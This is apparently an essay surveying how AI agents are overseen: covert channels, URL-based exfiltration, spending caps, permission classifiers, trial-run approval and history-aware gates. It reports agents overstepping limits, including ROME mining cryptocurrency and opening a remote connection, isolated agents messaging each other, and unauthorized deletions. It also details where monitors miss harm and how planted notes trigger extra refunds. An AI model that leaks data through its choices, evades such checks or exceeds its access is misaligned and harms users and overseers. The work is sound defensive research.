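
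In the outage, the memory note is a storage channel and the chat post is a legitimate channel. A pattern in the timing of the agent's requests would be a covert channel, or *side channel*. Such a channel lets information or influence out by a route that nobody intended for communication and nobody checks.

The simplest way to confine a program is total isolation, which bars it from calling any other program. Lampson called this impractical and proposed letting a confined program call others if the customer trusts them or they are also confined. Under this rule, an untrusted subagent or outside tool needs limits at least as strict as the agent's own. He also required that the program keep nothing from one call to the next, a requirement that an agent with lasting memory does not meet.

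For the remaining channels, Lampson proposed *masking*, which lets the customer determine everything that goes into them. The customer could compute the bill from a published price list. To mask the program's effect on the machine, the operating system might have to slow the program down or generate pointless disk activity. Since this could be inefficient, he suggested limiting how much information the channel can carry when the customer can tolerate some leakage.

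Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. His doubt supports the claim that no list of outputs is complete, but it also weakens the proposed remedy, because a list of routes to close will have gaps too. A covert channel is typically a side effect of trusted software working properly, as *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* points out, so testing the software for faults may not reveal it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that in July 2026 about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another communicated on an unsanctioned message board.

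### Reading a page sends its address

On the web, an agent's permission to read is hard to separate from its permission to write, because the agent fetches a page by sending the page's address to the site's owner, and that address can contain information. OpenAI gives the harmless example of a car-search link that reveals to the service that the user lives in London. This makes it hard to give an agent wide permission to read and narrow permission to write, even though that division seems natural.

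An attacker can get a model to request a web address that includes private data, such as the title of a document. According to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), the user may never notice, because the request can happen in the background while the agent loads an image or a preview. Willison (2026) reports a test in which Anthropic's web-fetching tool leaked a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links it finds in the pages it fetches.

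A list of trusted sites doesn't fully solve this. OpenAI says that a trusted site may forward the request to another site, and that a strict list produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them. OpenAI instead checks the exact address. The agent may fetch an address automatically only if a separate web crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already found it on the public web. An address that was already public is unlikely to contain the user's data. For any other address, the agent has to try another site or the user sees a warning first.

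OpenAI applies the same mechanism to searches and page visits by its research agent. It also offers a Lockdown Mode, which Willison notes limits outbound requests to block the last stage of a data theft. OpenAI promises only that its address rule prevents quiet leaks through the address itself. The agent still chooses which public pages to open, and that choice can also reveal information.

### How much a choice can carry

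Information theory gives an upper limit on how much. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If an agent chooses freely among *k* permitted options, anyone who sees the choice can learn up to log₂ *k* bits, and *n* such choices carry up to

C = n log₂ k

With 64 requests, each a choice among 16 options, C = 64 × 4 = 256 bits. This is enough to encode a 40-character access key, which contains 40 × 6 = 240 bits if each character is drawn from 64 possible symbols. The agent could send the key this way even if all 64 requests went to approved pages.

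By the same formula, halving the number of requests lowers the ceiling from 256 bits to 128, while halving the list from 16 options to 8 lowers it only to 192. The ceiling reaches zero only when the agent makes no requests or has a single option each time, and an agent limited in that way can't do research on the web. Real channels carry less than the ceiling because an agent normally chooses pages to suit its task and an observer may misread the choice.

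Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, measured how reliably an outside website can read such signals. An agent was researching a medical question, and the website offered it four references, only one of which suited what the agent needed next. The researchers tried six ways of inferring which reference that was.

| What the website observes | Ceiling in bits | Runs that produced a signal | Correct inferences when there was a signal |
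|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent makes a request | 1 | 95.8% | 89.6% |
| Which of *k* pages it opens | log₂ *k* | 98.7% | 93.8% |
| How many requests it makes, with *k* possible counts | log₂ *k* | 90.2% | 73.5% |
| The order in which it opens *m* pages | log₂ *m*! | 94.1% | 67.9% |
| When it makes a request, with *b* time ranges | log₂ *b* | 87.3% | 58.6% |
| How much data it downloads, with *b* size ranges | log₂ *b* | 41.5% | 62.4% |

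The simplest choice worked best. With four pages, each attempt can carry at most two bits, and the accuracy in the table corresponds to about one and a half bits, assuming wrong inferences are spread evenly over the other three pages. Timing, the classic covert channel, would carry only about a third of a bit on the same assumption.

Liang and colleagues then tested whether a website could combine many of an agent's choices to reconstruct what a user had asked. They used four agents, three models, 500 questions from the site StackExchange and 378 turns of conversation with invented users. They scored the results with F1, which is 1 when an attacker recovers everything and adds nothing false. The average score was 0.89 for the concepts in a question and 0.80 for the user's profile. The agents sent no private text, and nobody had to persuade them to break a rule. But the attacker had to control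 a website and place a link to it on a page the agent visited, so the scores don't show how much agents leak in ordinary browsing.

Four existing defences changed the scores by less than 0.03. One of them, FIDES, isn't designed to stop this kind of leak, because the agent's choice of steps carries the information. Full noninterference would forbid the leak, but it would also forbid most useful browsing.

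Liang and colleagues' own defence fetches a fixed amount of material that doesn't depend on the user's private data, and lets the agent choose from the local copy. This is close to Lampson's masking, because it hides the agent's real choice from the website. The defence lowered both scores to 0.39, so it narrowed the channel considerably but did not close it.

An overseer needs to know how much information an agent can leak in one task. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) argues that a claim about a covert channel is a claim about its capacity, and measures how much capacity remains after a monitor has examined an agent's outgoing traffic. How much leakage matters depends on the secret. An attacker who learns 20 bits of a 240-bit key still can't use it, but a single bit is enough to reveal whether a company has decided to sell a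 division. Overseers can usually narrow covert channels, but can rarely close them while the agent can still make choices that outsiders can see.

### Computing and money

An agent can also do harm through the resources it uses. *Let It Flow* (2025), a report on building the agent model ROME, describes a burst of firewall alerts from Alibaba Cloud, which hosted the training servers. The developers first suspected a wrong setting or an intruder, then found from their training records that the suspicious traffic coincided with runs in which the agent was calling tools and executing code. The agent had diverted graphics processors to mining cryptocurrency and opened a remote-access connection to an outside address, neither of which its tasks required.

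The mining diverted computing power from training and raised training costs. The first warning came from the network firewall's alerts, before anyone had noticed a problem in the agent's outputs or the training results. This is good evidence for placing some controls outside the agent, although the alerts did not prevent the behaviour from recurring in later runs.

In more ordinary cases, the agent is trying to do its job. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) describes an agent that started five large cloud servers to scan a hobbyist network. The bill reached $6,531 in 24 hours, for work that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done. Amazon later reduced the bill to $1,894. Issuing the commands that started the servers would have cost very little, so a cap on the model's own usage would not have helped.

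Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, describes a case from a report by Google Cloud and its security firm Mandiant. An agent reconciling a financial company's accounts encountered a corrupted empty value that its formatting tool couldn't handle. It kept trying to correct the record and made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour, at a total cost of about $50,000, or a little over three dollars a call. The loop, which involved no attacker, also disrupted live transactions.

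In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 63 confirmed reports of overspending by agents in 21 open-source projects. The largest documented loss was about $2,150. Repeated retries were the most common cause in a wider set of 110 entries, which includes requests for missing budget features. Retries accounted for 27 entries, and another 11 involved work handed to several agents. Khan searched for complaints about cost, so the collection shows that the problem recurs in independent projects but not how often it happens. The breakdown by cause is rough because two raters agreed only moderately on it.

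### A budget example

Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to an agent's record, the harness sends the whole record to the model each time, and input costs $1 per million tokens. Ignoring everything else, call number *i* costs *i* tenths of a cent, and *n* calls cost

$0.001 × n(n + 1)/2

A task that takes 20 calls costs 21 cents. If the agent gets stuck and makes 400 calls, the task costs $80.20, although no single call costs more than 40 cents. The run is 20 times as long but about 380 times as expensive. Real bills grow more slowly because providers charge less for text that the model has recently processed, and harnesses shorten long records. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* that input accounted for most of the cost of coding agents even with the discount for recently processed text.

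Companies can set the cap at several levels:

| Cap | Effect in the example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| $1 per call | Never applies | The number of calls |
| $10 per task | Stops the agent after 140 calls | The number of tasks, and anything billed elsewhere |
| $200 a day for the organization | Stops all agents after about 20 such tasks | One faulty agent can use up everyone's allowance |

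A company that combines the limits in the last two rows caps both the spending of a single stuck agent and the total spending of many agents. An annual budget alone is too coarse. *Bounded Loops* cites an engineering organization that used up its yearly AI budget in four months.

The right spending cap for a task is hard to choose in advance. Bai and colleagues ran eight models on 500 programming problems, four times each. The most expensive run on a problem typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, but in extreme cases it used 30 times as many tokens. Models underestimated how many tokens they would use, and their predictions correlated only weakly to moderately with actual use. A tight cap will therefore stop some runs that were going well. But the most expensive runs were no more accurate than moderately priced ones, and they repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. This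 suggests that a cap at a few times the usual cost would stop few runs that would have succeeded.

### Making a cap hold

How well a spending cap holds depends on how it is enforced. The harness in *GateTruth* (2026), a study of benchmarks for chip design, checks the budget between calls, so one long call can overshoot the limit before the next check. A system can instead reserve the highest likely cost before each call and refuse the call if too little of the budget remains. Khan built such a system and saw no overshoot in 382 live sessions. However, its default estimates reserved four to six times the actual cost, and it gives no firm guarantee for reasoning models, because providers charge for hidden reasoning that the limit on output doesn't cover.

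Subagents can also overspend a shared budget if several of them check the remaining balance at the same moment, because each may find enough money for its own call. This happened in all 30 of Khan's trials with an unprotected counter, but in none where the counter let only one agent reserve money at a time.

A cap also has to cover whatever the agent has started. Li and colleagues found that a harness can report a task as stopped while its process keeps running. Halting the agent would not have switched off the five servers. Only the cloud provider, or someone with control of the account, could have stopped the charges.

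Willison (2026), in *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, wants paid services to cut customers off at a set spending amount unless the customer chooses otherwise. He points out that a warning email at midnight doesn't help someone who is asleep. Google Cloud introduced spending caps for some of its services in July 2026. In September, Amazon's cloud business announced a monthly spending limit that pauses a project when the limit is reached, at first for a limited number of customers.

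But a hard cap can shut down something valuable. Willison expects most businesses to prefer errors to an unexpected bill of $10,000. That is probably right for an experiment left running overnight. It is less clear for the agent in the outage, which might reach its limit halfway through a repair and leave the service worse than before. A company could keep a reserve for such cases, but a person would have to be available to release it.

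### Harm within permitted access

The outage is a problem for this view because the agent can leak the key without exceeding any limit. It needs access to both the log and the chat service, its credentials are valid, and the post costs a fraction of a cent. The company could remove secrets from its logs or make its keys expire quickly, and it should probably do both. But these measures only cover secrets the company has thought of, and the next log may contain a customer's medical details, which can't be made to expire as keys can.

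Tighter limits also make an agent less useful. If a company forbade the agent to post to the channel, an engineer would have to write the updates during the outage. The refund agent's daily maximum is valuable because it limits the loss to a known amount, but the agent could still pay 20 fraudulent claims and refuse 20 honest ones without exceeding it. The maximum doesn't protect people whose honest claims the agent refuses.

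Lee and Lee acknowledge a related gap in their own system, which doesn't address forbidden outcomes that an agent assembles from permitted actions. They think this threat "probably matters most", since a planning agent's purpose is to break a goal into permitted steps. Their system also doesn't stop an agent from passing data it may lawfully hold to a subagent that isn't allowed to have it.

Supporters can reply that no single agent should hold all the access that a task requires. In the outage, one agent could read the logs without any connection to the outside, while another posted updates without access to the logs. Neither could leak the key alone. But the second agent can only report what the first sends it in a summary, which could include the key. Splitting the access greatly reduces the number of places where a leak can occur, but the company still needs to check that summary.

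## Can a system tell in advance which actions have consequences?

A gate that checks only consequential actions has to identify them before they run. This is easy for some tools. A refund tool always moves money and a calendar lookup never changes anything, so developers can label each tool once and the harness can act on the labels.

*Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) describes a test environment in which each tool has one of four labels. A *pure* tool only computes, a *read* tool looks something up, a *write* tool makes a change that can be corrected later, and a *destructive* tool does something that can't be undone, such as sending an email. An ordinary program can replay a run and check whether the user confirmed every destructive call.

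Labels that mark which tools have consequences are less dependable outside a test. Those in the Model Context Protocol are only advisory, so a harness can't assume that a tool's maker set them correctly. A shell command's effect also depends on the command itself, so a single label can't describe the whole shell, and something has to judge each call a coding agent makes.

### A stress test of auto mode

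*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) tested how well the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode makes this judgement when the user's request is vague. The classifier does not review most edits inside the project folder.

The AmPermBench benchmark has 128 requests for four kinds of maintenance: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting faulty services and deleting stored files. Some requests name the exact job to cancel. Others are vaguer, like "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". For each request, a fixed rule determines which items the user has authorized the agent to change. These items appear alongside similar ones that belong to other people or tickets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked through the requests with simulated command-line tools.

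The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 were harmful, meaning that they affected something the user had not authorized.

| | Harmful actions | Let through | Miss rate | Acceptable actions | Blocked | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged by the classifier | 91 | 64 | 70.3% | 69 | 22 | 31.9% |
| File edits that skipped the classifier | 51 | 51 | 100% | 42 | 0 | 0% |
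| All | 142 | 115 | 81.0% | 111 | 22 | 19.8% |

The 93 file edits made up 36.8% of all the actions. Anthropic had drawn the boundary so that the 51 harmful edits never reached the classifier, and a better classifier would not have stopped them. The classifier did receive the other 64 missed actions and wrongly allowed them.

Moving the action boundary to include edits would have helped less than the total suggests. If the classifier had also judged the edits, with the same error rates as on the other actions, the overall miss rate would have fallen from 81% to about 70%. It would also have blocked about 13 acceptable edits.

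File edits were common partly because the project folders contained files that recorded the state of the jobs, services and stored objects. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for a task, it often edited those files directly. Ji and colleagues stress that the agent was using the tool it had, not trying to get around the classifier. The share of edits is therefore weak evidence about everyday programming, where a colleague can usually review an edit before it affects anyone. It is more relevant to companies that keep the settings of live systems in project files, because an edit there can take effect as soon as another program reads the file.

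The classifier missed 94% of harmful actions when the request named a single target and 78% when the request covered a wide range, although part of this difference comes from the mix of tasks. Deleting one branch looks routine even if the branch belongs to a colleague. The classifier would need information about who owns the branch to detect the mistake, but Anthropic withholds the tool results that might include it.

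The classifier was stricter when a request concerned a live or shared system. Its miss rate fell from 88% to 75%, but its false-block rate rose from 9% to 35%. Across all the requests, the agent completed the task safely 32.8% of the time with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks, so auto mode made little difference here.

### Why Anthropic's figures are so different

Anthropic had reported that the classifier missed 17% of dangerous actions and blocked 0.4% of ordinary ones. Ji and colleagues do not think their result contradicts this, because the two tests used different material. The dangerous actions in Anthropic's test came from real sessions in which an agent had overstepped, and the ordinary ones were 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic employees. AmPermBench deliberately puts authorized and unauthorized targets side by side, which probably happens far less often in normal work.

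Anthropic's miss rate is also uncertain. The classifier missed about nine of 52 actions, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 52 came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the set excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Those may also be harder for a classifier to catch.

AmPermBench also has weaknesses. Ji and colleagues ran each request once, with one model, and used another model to classify which actions were harmful. A person rechecked 50 of those classifications and agreed with 44. This uncertainty is much too small to explain the gap between 17% and 70%, so the choice of material probably explains most of the gap.

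The test covers auto mode as it was in April 2026. By September, according to Anthropic, the classifier ran by default on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, and had several new rules that apply to the kinds of mistakes seen in AmPermBench. One blocks commands on a shared cluster that affect anything beyond what the user named, such as other people's jobs. Another blocks the agent from deleting persistent resources it did not create in the session, unless the user named them.

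Another rule covers commands that delete a whole folder when the folder's name is stored in a variable whose value the classifier can't determine. The agent can rerun the command with the actual path written out, which gives the classifier the missing information.

Anthropic also reports tests in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks at first, and 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the state and visibility of repositories. AmPermBench uses vague requests rather than attacks, so these figures don't show how the new version would do on it. The classifier still doesn't check edits inside the project folder, except in a few protected locations, so most of the 51 harmful edits would presumably still get through.

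### Running the command before approving it

Better rules can't help when the command's text doesn't determine its effect. *Shall We Approve?* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and compile the program again. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, a standard pair of commands. A file in the project, the Makefile, determines what `clean` deletes. It deletes only the build folder in one project but the source code and the project's history in another. An approver that reads only the request and the command has to treat both cases alike, which is the problem behind the argument from partial views.

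The paper's solution, CAPER, bases the decision on what the command actually does:

1. CAPER takes a snapshot of the agent's sandbox and runs the command there with the network switched off. It records what the command's programs do and holds back their output from the agent.
2. It condenses the record into a short *effects report*. The report lists lasting file changes, attempted network connections, output to the agent, and reads of passwords or keys.
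3. A language model receives the user's request, the conversation, the command and the report. It decides whether the effects fall within the task.
4. If the model allows the command, CAPER keeps the result and passes the output to the agent. If not, CAPER restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

The report is typically under one kilobyte, compared with more than 60 kilobytes for the full record. In one test, an agent ran a script whose name suggested it checked which outside packages the project used. The report showed that the script had read a credentials file and tried to contact outside addresses, which neither the request nor the command had indicated, so CAPER blocked it.

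CAPER's developers tested it on two benchmarks. One of them, *SABER* (2026), judges coding agents by their actions and the state in which they leave the project, because an agent that refuses some bad requests can still do damage while carrying out others. The developers used 682 of its tasks, each pairing a development request with a particular harm, such as a leaked password or lost data.

The developers built the other benchmark themselves by extending the tests for YoloFS, the file-staging system described earlier. It has 102 dangerous tasks in which a tool the user asks for also does hidden damage. Each is matched with a safe version that has the same request and command but harmless code inside the tool, a pairing that Cordon's evaluation lacked.

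| System | Harmful outcomes, *SABER* tasks | Harmful outcomes, hidden-harm tasks | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval step | 19.7% | 71.6% | n/a |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | n/a |
| CAPER | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

CAPER did better than all six existing systems in the comparison. The best of the others left harm in 14.8% of the *SABER* tasks and 35.3% of the hidden-harm tasks. YoloFS relies on the agent to undo any damage, and the agent undid something in 66 of 102 runs on the hidden-harm tasks.

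The developers used the same OpenAI model as the classifier in auto mode and as the approver in CAPER. This makes the designs easier to compare, but it also means that auto mode's scores are not those of the product that Anthropic ships.

CAPER also reduced the number of tasks that agents finished. The agent safely completed 57.4% of the *SABER* tasks without an approval step and 48.6% with CAPER. More runs ended with the agent declining the task or stopping to ask the user.

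### Predicted and observed effects

CAPER also varied what the approver received on the hidden-harm tasks. In one version, the model had to predict a command's effects from the command's text and the files it referred to.

| What the approver received | Harmful outcomes | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Request, conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
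| The same, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Prediction prevented slightly more harm than observation, but the approver blocked about three in five of the harmless twins of dangerous commands. It identified commands that might be dangerous but could not determine whether they were. Trial runs showed that nearly all of the harmless twins were safe.

When a weaker approver saw the effects observed in a trial run, it blocked 4.9% of the safe twins instead of 53.9%, but harmful outcomes rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. A trial run can produce evidence of damage, but the approver still has to recognise it.

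### Effects that leave the machine

CAPER can undo only what happens inside the sandbox. If a trial run sent a real payment, the money would be gone before the approver read the report. CAPER therefore switches the network off and records any attempt to connect. This can catch a script that should not use the network at all, but it can't show what a remote service would have done with a legitimate request. In the outage described earlier, the harness could test a repair on a copy of the files, but not the post to the on-call channel or a restart of the live service.

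The *SABER* results leave the same gap, because the benchmark simulates its network services. Its sandboxes also don't reproduce a company's cloud permissions or long-running services.

Even on the machine, CAPER covers only shell commands, so it would not have done a trial run of the harmful file edits in AmPermBench. The report also describes only one execution, and a program that depends on the date or on chance may behave differently the next time. CAPER avoids this problem for the command it is evaluating by keeping the result of the trial instead of running the command again.

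When an action can't be tried out first, a system can only predict its consequences. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested guardrails in which a language model forecasts a proposed action's consequences. They compared agents without forecasts, agents that could use forecasts as advice, and agents whose actions the guardrail blocked until the forecast was acceptable. They ran four models on digital office tasks and simulated household tasks.

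Blocking raised the safety scores of all four models on the digital tasks by 3 to 10 points out of 100. On the household tasks, the share of runs that were both successful and confirmed safe rose for one model and fell for the other three. Advice alone lowered the safety scores of two models on the digital tasks. Blocking used about six times as many tokens as running without forecasting on the digital tasks and three times as many on the household tasks.

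The forecasts became less reliable further into the future, and overseers need them most for delayed consequences. Zhao and colleagues also found that safety gains could persist when they corrupted the forecasts, so some of the benefit may come from making the agent reconsider, whatever the forecast contains. Prediction can still be worthwhile for an expensive and irreversible action, but these results give little reason to rely on it to identify consequential actions.

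### The same operation, with and without permission

A system that knew every effect of an action in advance would still have to decide whether the user had permitted the action. For example, an employee may issue a refund while a manager's delegation is active but not after the manager withdraws it, even if the amount, the customer and the tool call are the same in both cases.

Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, built a benchmark of 50 scenarios from such cases. Each scenario describes one operation in four contexts, two that permit it and two that forbid it. A checker that judges only the operation gives the same answer in all four contexts, so it gets two of them wrong. Three security experts labelled the 200 contexts independently, and all three agreed on 186.

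The researchers tested eight checkers on 160 of these cases. Two checkers, one built on the general model Qwen3.5-27B and the other on OpenAI's safeguard model, made no mistakes. Qwen3Guard let through 72 of the 80 forbidden operations, which is unsurprising because it looks for unsafe content and a refund contains none.

Qwen3.5-27B correctly judged 99.1% of a further 1,215 requests with formal access rules. It wrongly approved only one, letting a user view a folder because he owned a document inside it, although owning a document gave him no right to the folder. A smaller model from the same family approved 261 of 448 forbidden requests.

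The best scores are far above those of auto mode in AmPermBench, perhaps partly because the checkers had different evidence. Jing and colleagues gave each checker the policy and the record of who had permitted what, while auto mode's classifier had only the user's words and the agent's calls. The models and tasks also differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a capable model can often judge permission once somebody has assembled the relevant facts. In a working company, those facts may be scattered across emails and several databases.

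The study also shows why a low number of harmful actions can be a misleading sign of good protection. In one format, the checker had to set out the policy's requirements and its evidence along with the decision. The smaller Qwen model gave no usable decision in 117 to 124 of the 160 cases, and the harness blocked all of those. At most two forbidden operations went through in any run, but only 10 to 13 of the 80 permitted ones went through.

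When the researchers forced the checker's output into a valid form, every decision became usable, and the checker allowed 68 or 69 of the permitted operations and up to six forbidden ones. Most of the earlier blocks had been failures to answer, so an overseer who counted them as refusals would have misjudged the checker.

### When the approved action changes

A correct approval can also go out of date. Suppose an engineer approves a deployment script that reads a second file setting who may access the company's storage. If someone edits the second file before the script runs, a gate that checks only the script won't detect the change. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) describes a wider class of failures in which the harness runs something other than what a person approved, even without an attacker.

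Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, examined 5,251 saved changes, or *commits*, in 20 public software projects to measure how often they alter the files that an approved file relies on. Of these commits, 542 altered a file that the approved run would read, and 296 of the 542 (54.6%) left the approved file itself untouched. All were part of ordinary development. Hossen chose projects whose scripts rely on other files, and one project supplied 130 of the 296 cases. Without that project, the share is 43.6%.

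The simplest remedy is to approve a snapshot of the whole project and run exactly that snapshot. But then any later change cancels the approval, even a spelling fix in the documentation. A rule saved with "don't ask again" is meant to last through such changes, so it needs to be tied to less than the whole project.

Hossen proposes a *receipt* that covers only the files the run is set up to read. Let *H* be a function that turns any content into a short fingerprint, so that a change to the content changes the fingerprint. If the files have names p₁, …, pₙ and contents c₁, …, cₙ, the receipt is

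R = H(p₁, H(c₁), …, pₙ, H(cₙ))

The harness stores R when a person approves the run and computes it again just before the run starts. If the two values differ, it requests a new approval. In the 20 projects, about one commit in ten would have triggered such a request.

In one demonstration, Hossen changed a single line in a settings file, which cut the number of human approvals required for high-risk changes from one to zero. A check on the approved policy file accepted the edit, but a check on the receipt rejected it.

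Listing the files is harder than computing the fingerprint. Hossen asked Codex and Claude Code to produce receipts for four tasks. They computed the fingerprint correctly in 61 of 62 cases, and 59 of the receipts covered every file they should have. But for one cloud deployment, 16 runs produced five different lists, and two runs left out all 42 files that defined what the deployment would create. Both receipts were valid in form, so a gate that relied on them would have accepted any change to those 42 files.

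Hossen therefore recommends that the harness compute the receipt itself and take the list from a source it can verify, such as the deployment tool's own record of the files it loads. Even a complete list covers only files in the project. If an outside package or a cloud service changes after the approval, the receipt stays the same, and the command may do something nobody approved.

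## Can harm spread over harmless-looking steps be stopped at a single step?

A gate that correctly predicted the effect of every command could still miss harm that comes from several commands together. In the outage described earlier, the agent is allowed to read the log and post to the team's channel, but it shouldn't post the key it found in the log. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) presents 483 test cases in which every tool call except the last looks harmless, and the attacks succeeded 91.2% of the time on average across eight agents. The earlier calls were scripted, so the figure shows how often agents took the final step, not how often they would have gone through the whole sequence. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that defences designed for single exchanges did not reliably stop attacks spread over many exchanges.

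### What memory adds to a gate

A gate without memory allows or blocks each call based on that call alone. If it allows call *a* and call *b*, it also allows any sequence of the two, however long, so the only rules it can enforce exactly are lists of permitted calls.

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) uses the example of a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. A gate that checks each step with no memory of earlier steps can forbid all reading, forbid all sending, or allow sending after reading. None of these matches the rule, which permits reading at any time and sending until a file has been read.

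A monitor needs only one bit of memory to stop a program from sending after it has read a file. Schneider describes such a monitor with two states. It starts by permitting everything, and once the program reads a file, it permits everything except sending. It blocks a single step, the send, without having to find anything suspicious in either the read or the send.

Memory also lets a gate limit how often something happens. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies Schneider's theory to agents and gives the example of a daily cap *c* on payments to any one recipient. The gate keeps a running total *s* for each recipient and allows a payment *v* only if *s* + *v* ≤ *c*, so it can refuse a small payment if earlier small payments have brought the total close to the cap.

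### Which rules a gate can enforce

Schneider proved that a monitor that works by stopping a run can enforce only *safety properties*. If a run breaks such a rule, it does so at some definite point, and nothing that happens later can repair it. Write *P* for the set of acceptable runs, σ for a run, σ[..i] for its first *i* steps and τ for any continuation. Then:

σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i ∀τ: σ[..i]τ ∉ P

If the harm is something the agent does, some step completes it, however many innocent steps came before. A gate with the full record of the agent's steps and the right rule can block that step and allow the others, which favours checking at a single step.

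A gate can't enforce a rule that something must happen. In Schneider's example, a customer pays for a service. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else until the service is delivered, but it can't make the seller deliver. Ray's similar rule for agents is that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. The gate can't undo a payment that has gone through, and refusing payments beforehand would also stop runs in which the confirmation would have followed. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports that when a gate refused wrong bookings and let the run continue, the remaining failures were things the agent should have done and didn't.

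A monitor also cannot enforce noninterference, because that property depends on comparing different runs and a monitor observes only one. Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent information flow enforce a stricter rule. This is why provenance labels would also stop a harmless post about the outage.

Even an enforceable rule fails if the monitor doesn't recognise the steps the rule refers to. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some "buried deep within the bowels of the target", and that the rule must cover all of them. An agent with a shell has very many ways to send one.

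### The Chinese Wall

*The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) describes a rule from finance under which the files an analyst may read depend on the files they have already read. A market analyst may advise any company, but not two that compete with each other. An analyst may start with the files of either Oil Company A or Oil Company B, but may not then read the other's. In both cases, the analyst may still read Bank A's files.

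No file is off limits at the start, so a fixed list of permissions can't express the rule and still leave analysts free to choose. The computer instead records who has read what. Let *y* be the company that a file concerns and *x* the group of competitors that the company belongs to. An analyst may open file *r* only if every file *c* that the analyst has already opened satisfies

x_c ≠ x_r or y_c = y_r

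Brewer and Nash attach this history to the person, not to each combination of person and program. Otherwise, an analyst could read both competitors' files by using a different program for each. A harness would have the same flaw if it started an empty record for each subagent or session.

Even with one history per person, information can still pass between competitors indirectly. An analyst who has read Oil Company A's files could copy something into Bank A's files, where a colleague who works on Oil Company B could read it. Brewer and Nash therefore also forbid writing to one company's files while able to read another company's confidential data. This rule prevents the leak but is very restrictive, because an analyst who has read two companies' files can no longer write to either. An agent that reads from many sources and keeps notes would constantly run into the same restriction.

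### How much history, and where to block

Debates about whether to check "each step" or "the whole run" often combine two separate choices. A designer must decide how much of the history the check receives and at which steps it may block the agent.

| | Can block before each consequential step | Can block only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Receives only the pending output | Permission rules for tool calls | Filter on the final answer |
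| Receives the history | Chinese Wall | Cordon |

In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012) formally distinguish actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. One of their rules forbids logging in for three units of time after a failure. The monitor can't prevent the failure or stop the clock, but it can observe both and refuse the login. Another rule requires a delivery within three units of time after a request. The monitor can't enforce this one, because the passage of time breaks it.

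Giving a check more history should help in principle. Ray proves that, for any given miss rate, the lowest achievable false-block rate never rises when a check receives more information. But this result is about the best possible check, and a real classifier can get worse with more to read, as Anthropic found when it gave auto mode's classifier the agent's messages and tool results.

### Tracing each part of an action to its source

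*Blocking at the Boundary* tests blocking at a single step with access to the full history. Liu and colleagues paired each of 479 attacked runs with a normal run of the same task. Every attack takes at least two connected steps, while the agent continues its ordinary work. The runs contain 3,112 actions to judge, of which 1,140 should be blocked. An action counts as harmful only if the planted text caused it and it advanced the attacker's aim. Ordinary actions in attacked runs count as acceptable, so a checker can't score well by stopping everything once it suspects an attack.

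In the attacked version of the shop-refund task, the response to the first of the two proper refunds includes a planted note. According to the note, the earlier refund on another order bounced and never reached the customer. The agent compares the order, amount and recipient with the shop's genuine records, and they match. It then issues a third refund of $3,612.59 and lists it in an otherwise complete report. A check of the refund call alone would find a real order, a real customer and a correct amount.

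Liu and colleagues' checker, Path-Aligned Attribution or PAA, works in three stages:

1. **List the sources.** Code lists every text in the record and marks which ones an attacker could have influenced. That means everything except the system's basic instructions and the user's request. A language model then extracts what the user asked for, and code confirms that each item quotes the request.
2. **Trace the action.** The model splits the pending action into parts, such as the operation, the recipient and the amount. For each part, it looks for the source of the value and for whatever led the agent to choose it. Code verifies that the quoted passages exist.
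3. **Judge the influence.** The model assesses whether the user's task justifies this use of the source, whether the source changed the action materially, and whether other evidence contradicts it.

PAA blocks the action if a source that an attacker could have influenced had an unjustified, material effect on any part of the action, and that source either steered the agent without the authority to do so or conflicted with other evidence. In the refund case, copying the amount from the planted note would be an ordinary use of data. But the decision to pay also came from the note, and the note's claim conflicted with the shop's records, so PAA blocked the refund.

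The table compares PAA with ARGUS, the strongest rival when both used Claude Sonnet 5. ARGUS also traces actions to trusted sources.

| Actions judged | PAA: harmful actions caught | PAA: false-block rate | ARGUS: harmful actions caught | ARGUS: false-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, all | 86.1% | 6.0% | 44.1% | 32.5% |
| Codex, all | 86.0% | 7.7% | 47.3% | 15.8% |
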